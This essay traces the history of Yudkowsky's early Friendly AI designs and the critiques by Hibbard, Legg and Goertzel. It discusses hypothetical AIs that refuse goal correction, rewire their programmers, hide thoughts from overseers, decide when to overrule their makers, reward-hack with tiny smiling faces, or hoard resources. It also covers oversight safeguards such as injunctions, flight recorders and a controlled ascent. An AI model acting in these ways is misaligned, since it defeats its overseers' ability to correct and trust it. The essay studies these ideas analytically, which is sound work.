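Programmers can be sincere and still be wrong about what is good, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what causes their moral judgements. He called this approach "shaper/anchor semantics". The causes, or shapers, include beliefs about the world, ways of reasoning and traits that all humans share.

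Yudkowsky told a story that illustrates this, although he used it for a slightly different purpose. On an imaginary planet, two parties called the Dexters and the Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. An AI that copied the opinion of its Dexter programmers would send cars to the right regardless of the accident figures. An AI that understood why they held that opinion could check the figures, and might send cars to the left.

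Yudkowsky hoped that any team that followed the method would end up with the same AI, "the Friendly AI", whatever its members believed at the start. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard summarised the underlying definition in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). The AI has to sort the contents of human minds into a "panhuman" layer (common to everyone), a "gaussian" layer (apparently traits that vary along a bell curve) and a "personality" layer, and then arrive at a form of altruism that draws only on the first two. Leaving out the personality layer should keep the individual programmers' quirks out of the result.

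"Creating Friendly AI" preserves much of Yudkowsky's hope from the 1990s that the machine would end up with a better morality than its makers. But he no longer expected every sufficiently intelligent mind to develop one. The AI would have to start with some correct ideas about Friendliness and learn the rest from humans. He also thought the method could work for people who consider morality subjective, because even their moral opinions have causes that they share with others.

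In June 2002 a subscriber to another mailing list, SL4, asked what evidence there was for shared moral traits. Yudkowsky cited an argument by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. This gives reason to think that people share much of the psychology behind their moral judgements, but not that they would all reach the same conclusions if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky's hope for a single Friendly AI depends on people coming close to such agreement.

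### An AI that expects to find mistakes in itself

All of this reasoning runs on code that the programmers may have got wrong. Yudkowsky's answer was "causal validity semantics", in which the AI treats its own design as the work of people who meant to build something and may have failed. *What is Friendly AI?* compares this to an AI that believes the sky is blue only because a programmer typed it in. If the programmer retracts the statement, the AI loses its reason for believing it. In the same way, the AI has no reason to follow a programming error just because it is in the code.

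*Creating Friendly AI* has four short imaginary conversations about such errors. In each of them a programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer is horrified. What happens next depends on the design:

| Design | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A fixed goal | It refuses to change the goal, because that would mean fewer copies |
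| A higher goal of satisfying the programmer with its goals | It plans to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction |
| Causal validity semantics | It agrees that it misunderstood, but it has already transformed the American Midwest |
| The same, with better use of external reference semantics, some strict rules and practice at catching mistakes | It asks before it does anything |

In his June 2002 post, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer teaching these cases to an AI called Aileen. The programmer's horror suggests, but does not prove, that somebody built the AI wrongly. For example, selfish programmers who had hoped to become kings of the world might be horrified by an altruistic AI that was wiser than they were. Aileen should ask whether the programmers would still object if they were more intelligent.

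Until Aileen is well above the human level, it should normally assume that the programmers are right. If it goes along with programmers who are wrong, somebody can probably fix the mistake later, but overruling programmers who are right could be irreversible. Aileen then works out an exception for itself. If the programmers start contradicting their own earlier advice on recognising mistakes, just to win its agreement, they are more likely to be the ones who are wrong.

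Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented causal validity semantics in 2000, and that anything he could imagine going wrong with the design should look wrong to the AI too. This assurance is limited because the most worrying errors are the ones he could not imagine. He also did not want the AI to obey forever. At some point it would be entitled to overrule its makers, and it would have to judge for itself when.

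### Rules for a young AI

Yudkowsky still rejected coercion in 2001, but for a different reason than in 1998. He now argued that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He did want safeguards, which a Friendly AI would understand and help build in case a later version of itself went wrong.

Some of these were "injunctions", rules that the AI follows even when they seem pointless in a particular case, as a person might always leave for the airport half an hour early. An "ethical injunction" has no exceptions, because a young AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason. Yudkowsky's main example was that the AI must never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers, even if it expects them to panic when they discover a thought, because they would probably be right to panic.

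Yudkowsky noted that a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to see when the rule no longer applies, but that a young AI that thinks it has become intelligent enough has probably malfunctioned. He suggested letting the rule expire once the AI is more intelligent than any human by a healthy margin, and he was willing to rely on the AI's own estimate of its intelligence. He argued that humans evolved to overrate themselves and that an AI would not have this tendency. The margin was meant to allow for honest mistakes in the AI's estimate.

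Yudkowsky also described a "flight recorder" that would store every input to the AI on media that nobody could alter, so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. This would be very expensive, and he did not expect the institute to have the money "from Day One". The cheaper version was a system, built with the AI's help, that would continuously write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts. If an intention to hide something showed up in the summary, it would be on record before the AI could act on it.

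The last safeguard was the "controlled ascent". The Alignment Forum's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, describes it as a temporary delay in which the programmers ask the AI to hold off on rapid self-improvement while they catch up on Friendliness work. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar pause in March 2000, but the new design gives the AI a reason to wait, since it still has things to learn from the programmers. Because the programmers can only ask, the pause helps them catch up only if the AI already wants to be Friendly.

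### The guidelines for other projects

The institute turned parts of the design into recommendations for other AI developers, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. The wording given here is as Hibbard quoted it in his critique. The design recommendations were about how an AI learns its own supergoal. Recommendation 3 dealt with "changes to supergoal content", and recommendation 5 with "programmers' intentions". Recommendation 5 also required an AI with causal validity semantics to model the process that had led to its own creation. Other recommendations used the terms "valid", "good" and "mistaken", which Hibbard complained had no rigorous definition.

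In his May 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that the guidelines were never meant to make programmers act against their will. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them. The guidelines could show a willing researcher what to study, but they gave a funder or a government little to check.

*What is Friendly AI?* more modestly suggests that a project should probably use uncertain supergoals if its AI is general enough to represent them. It compares this to the Y2K bug, caused by programs that stored years as two digits, which would have been trivial to avoid but was very costly to fix afterwards. The institute knew of only one current project advanced enough to take even the first steps.

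### Policy

*Creating Friendly AI* ends with a chapter on policy, which covers regulation, relinquishment (giving up the development of a dangerous technology) and selective support for safer projects. In the table of contents, the first two each have a minus sign and the third has a plus sign.

In passages that Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky predicted that any rules Congress passed would be "completely unworkable". He thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI. His own history is awkward for this argument, because in 1998 he was designing a seed AI himself while rejecting Bostrom's advice to give such machines moral drives.

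*What is Friendly AI?* repeats the case from *The Plan to Singularity* for developing AI before nanotechnology. It adds the newer argument that faster computers make it easier to create an AI but no easier to make one Friendly, so a long delay favours people who do not understand what they are building. This is a stronger reason to start research on Friendliness early than to hurry the AI itself, because researchers could also use the extra years to make progress on Friendliness.

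### The plan to build it soon

The institute still intended to build the AI itself. Yudkowsky set out his theory of how to do it in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), which *Creating Friendly AI* takes as background. He expected a seed AI to perceive computer code directly, through a sense designed for it, much as people see shapes. He thought it could also combine conscious thought with the brute-force search of a chess computer, examining a million positions in a fraction of a second while it considered a move. In the same year, the institute took up its own programming language, Flare.

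*What is Friendly AI?* states the institute's belief that somebody could create true AI within ten years, and admits that this was not a cautious forecast. It also estimates that making the AI Friendly would take little effort compared with creating it. The article gives no calculation for this estimate, and the institute had not yet done either.

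## What did critics object to, and why did Yudkowsky himself move on?

*Creating Friendly AI* opened with endorsements from Ben Goertzel and Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who chaired the Foresight Institute. Drexler wrote that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". Other early readers wanted to see a program.

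The journalist Declan McCullagh wrote about the draft as soon as it appeared. In a letter to him dated 19 April, Yudkowsky complained that the article said too much about himself and too little about Friendly AI (*More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, 2001). He had attended neither high school nor college, and he wanted people to judge him by his current work. He was also exasperated that people were angry with the institute for having no code, when it openly said it had none and was begging for money to start writing some.

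On the Extropians list the same day, Eugene Leitl wrote that nothing convinces better than a killer demo. Adrian Tymes agreed and said that he had once offered to write part of the software, but that Yudkowsky had asked him to wait. Yudkowsky replied that work on Flare, the institute's programming language, could not start without at least one full-time person to run it, and that he had been too busy with Friendly AI.

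A demo might have shown that the institute could build an AI, but much less about Friendliness, because Yudkowsky had designed his safeguards for a machine that might become superintelligent within hours.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, criticized the Singularity in an essay on the politics of transhumanism, calling it a "techno-Rapture" for technology enthusiasts with little power of their own. In January 2002 he told Yudkowsky that he had found no explicit political viewpoint in the institute's work. Yudkowsky confirmed this. He regarded human politics as a temporary means to a transhuman end, and wrote that "it doesn't get much more apolitical than that".

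### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard thought ignoring politics was a fundamental error. This was the first of four criticisms he sent to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003, and Yudkowsky answered all four the next day.

Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. Corporations would design their machines to value profit, and governments would design theirs to value political and military power. He thought well-meaning researchers could not prevent this, because wealthy organisations would buy their discoveries or the state would seize them, as had happened to some encryption research in the 1970s. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement could force the owners to build AIs that served everyone, and that a government agency would have to monitor the work and enforce the rules.

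Yudkowsky was more afraid of accidents than of bad intentions. He thought that people who built an AI to gain power would fail to take over the world and might well destroy it, "because the AI would not hear what they thought they had said". He also thought that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would know how to give it values that represented the whole species, so there was nothing to fight over. He found it hard to believe that someone with that skill would use it for something "so small and mean". Later that month he added that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

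Yudkowsky's faith in the character of competent programmers was a weak point. In the 1990s he had believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, and he was now saying something similar about the people who could build one. Bostrom's 1998 remark that some very intelligent humans are very wicked applies here too. The fear of accidents does not rule out regulation either. Yudkowsky worried that people with enough computing power might create an AI by brute force, without understanding it, and he could not write rules that would make such a project safe, but a government can forbid a project without knowing how to do that.

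Hibbard's second criticism, that the guidelines left terms undefined, was also political, because a company could interpret those terms to suit itself. Yudkowsky conceded the gap and called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He agreed that it was alarming not to have such a theory yet. But he saw no chance of forcing an unwilling company to build a Friendly AI, however precise the definitions.

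Another problem was timing. Hibbard pointed out that the definition of Friendliness required sorting human minds into layers, which only a superintelligence could do, and that until then the programmers were free to choose the values that guided the AI. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not act in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it should do what its programmers said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He accepted that the theory would be incomplete until it specified how to teach the AI.

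Finally, Hibbard objected that the design treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which means updating probabilities based on evidence. He thought intelligence also needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which rewards and punishments shape behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that both emerge from Bayesian reasoning, and he compared the idea of non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. The two men were partly addressing different questions, because knowing how beliefs ought to change is not enough to build a machine that can update them quickly enough to be useful.

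### Smiling faces

Hibbard had published a proposal of his own in a computer graphics journal in 2001. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as an innate emotion, so that human happiness rewards the machines and unhappiness punishes them. The more powerful machines would learn to predict people's future happiness and act to increase it. Hibbard described the emotion as unconditional love for all humans.

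Yudkowsky criticised this plan in a draft book chapter, and the two argued about it in June 2006. Yudkowsky feared that a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Early on, the machine cannot make such pictures, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the reward from the pictures outweighs any number of human frowns.

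A small error in scoring would be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that the machine scores a happy person at 1 and a microscopic picture at 0.001. If each picture weighs a billionth of a gram, the matter in one 70-kilogram person makes 70 trillion pictures, with a total score of 70 billion. To be safe, the machine has to score the pictures at almost exactly zero, and do the same for every other imitation of happiness that a superintelligence might invent.

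Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that a tiny picture would certainly not fool it. He had also revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep updating its idea of humans and human happiness, based on whether the humans it currently recognised agreed. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so it does not look over its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing.

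Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point. A superintelligence might know that its makers wanted happy people and still have no reason to prefer them to pictures of happy people. Hibbard's revision gives people some influence over the machine, but the machine would then have a reason to influence whether they agree.

*Creating Friendly AI* had tried to solve this problem by making the AI's goals a guess about what its programmers meant. By 2006 Yudkowsky did not defend that design either. He told Hibbard that it was "a legitimate example of what not to do", and asked only that anyone who quoted it make clear he had moved on.

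### A third kind of optimiser

Yudkowsky had begun to move on before Hibbard wrote his critique. The contingency plan Yudkowsky described in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* had let him doubt his old theory without changing his plans very much, because each time he doubted it, he found new arguments for the same strategy. He later thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything that depended on the old theory. Instead he repeated the standard arguments against relinquishment, and the institute planned to start coding as soon as it had the money.

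His letter to McCullagh and his posts from that autumn support this account. On 15 October 2001, Yudkowsky still thought the Singularity was most likely to come between 2008 and 2010. In the same discussion, he called it "pretty straightforward" to keep human failings out of an AI built to his design. He also invited the list to name one of his failings, because he believed he had "fewer than usual".

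The following year he drafted "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter that was not published until 2007. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, writing it made him think about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites because evolution works by blind trial in the real world, while a person can imagine results in advance. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked a lot like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for humans to build. He later compared this reply to insisting that a flying machine needs feathers because one doesn't understand how flight works.

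Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science fiction story that he never finished. Its plot depended on an imaginary physical effect that guarantees a certain outcome, and therefore also guarantees whatever has to happen first. If the effect guarantees that a letter arrives at noon, the postman must have set out that morning, so his alarm clock must have rung. Nobody planned these events, and the effect has no mind and did not evolve.

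Yudkowsky now had a third example, alongside evolution and human intelligence. All three steered the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

People who picture a machine with goals easily imagine it wondering whether those goals are wise, or realising that its programmers meant something else. The new idea removed this temptation, because it is harder to imagine an effect that makes letters arrive doing either. Yudkowsky came to see an AI as a model that predicts the results of possible actions, together with a utility function that scores those results.

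Suppose a machine can take one of two actions. It predicts that the first will leave ten people alive and no paperclips, and that the second will leave nobody alive and 1,000 paperclips. If its utility function counts people, it takes the first action, and if the function counts paperclips, it takes the second. A more intelligent machine would predict more accurately and find more actions to compare, but its utility function would still count the same thing.

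In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky rated it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence could end up with arbitrary goals, because he thought goals with better reasons behind them would replace the others. In 2001 he was still unsure whether a superintelligence could have the goal of turning everything into paperclips. After 2002 he thought one could be built to steer the future toward any outcome.

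Objective morality could still exist, but a machine might discover a moral truth, add it to its model of the world and choose whichever action scores highest anyway. Bostrom had told Yudkowsky much the same in December 1998. The argument shows only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. How likely people are to build one depends on how they go about it.

Yudkowsky now concluded that his 1997 design would "definitely, no two ways about it" have wiped out humanity. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. In his early argument, the machine was to search for an unknown goal. Computers and energy are useful for almost any goal, so it would have collected them while it searched.

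In 1998 Yudkowsky thought such a machine would stop acting if it became certain that all goals had zero value, but any doubt would have kept it collecting.

### Not ready to write code

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, dates this realisation to late 2002. He did not tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. But he also refused to take comfort in never having had code to run, since he had intended to write it.

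As a result, he stopped planning to start writing code. He had to say "I'm not ready to write code", which he thought greatly lowered a researcher's status in his field. He also no longer thought it was enough to be more careful than his competitors. He had always accepted that he could die, but he had not really felt that the future could be lost. He now believed that even the best project available could kill everyone, and that no argument for taking a risk makes the risk smaller. The only safe course would have been to refuse to go on until he knew it was safe.

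He was still keeping to this in 2008, when he told a commenter that his past failures had stopped him from writing code "as yet". He said he had spent the time working on better theories of Friendly AI and preparing for somebody else to take over.

Commenting on the same essay, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that the new plan would probably fail. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would be beaten by another team.

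Yudkowsky replied that "Do the right thing" describes the whole AI, so Friendliness was not a separate part to design. Working on Friendly AI therefore meant working on AI while ruling out unstable designs. He compared the problem to a blank wall that a climber either gets over or does not, regardless of how little time there is or how badly rivals are doing. Legg answered that Yudkowsky's small group was still attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Most AI researchers Legg had talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts, and he would rather somebody built a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would.

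Another commenter objected that reaching the Singularity sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. The commenter argued that a plan with even a 1% chance of working was already a Friendly AI design, though a poor one, and that people should use it if doom were otherwise almost certain.

The disagreement comes down to how safe an AI a hurried project can build. Neither man offered figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving a careless rival's AI and a 90% chance of surviving a careful team's AI, but the careful team has only a 5% chance of finishing first. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then about 5.5%. Now suppose hurrying raises the team's chance of finishing first to 40%. If humanity has a 20% chance of surviving the hurried AI, the overall chance rises to 8.6%, and Legg is right. If the hurried AI is no safer than the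 rival's, the overall chance falls to 1%, and Yudkowsky is right to wait.

Goertzel also joined the discussion, responding to Yudkowsky's remark that his field had no concept for someone who intends to build an AI but is still working out how. Goertzel replied that people called this theoretical AI research. He doubted that theory alone would produce a breakthrough, but thought that people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to guide the next steps if one came from elsewhere. He later criticized the institute's main warning in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. He accepted that advanced AI might threaten human survival, but wrote that he had never found a clear argument for the institute's much stronger claim and had to construct one himself.

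### What came after

In May 2004 Yudkowsky replaced his definition of Friendliness. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Helping Fred means giving him box B, which holds the diamond.

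The AI would combine humanity's wishes by weighing their strength as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong and consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI was to shut down safely or call a programmer.

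Yudkowsky warned in the same document that defining Friendliness was easier than finding any goal that a self-improving AI could keep without wiping out humanity. He gave the smiling faces as an example of how this could go wrong.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called the new theory an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined terms such as "good". But he thought it had the same political weakness. If humanity's wishes did not agree, the institute's AI would not create a superintelligence, and nothing would stop someone else from creating one. He also doubted that the institute could be first, given competitors such as Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense.

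Yudkowsky, who had argued against both regulation and relinquishment in 2001, eventually turned to politics himself. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. The regulation Hibbard wanted in 2003 would have made AI serve the public, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop everyone, including government researchers, from building superintelligence.
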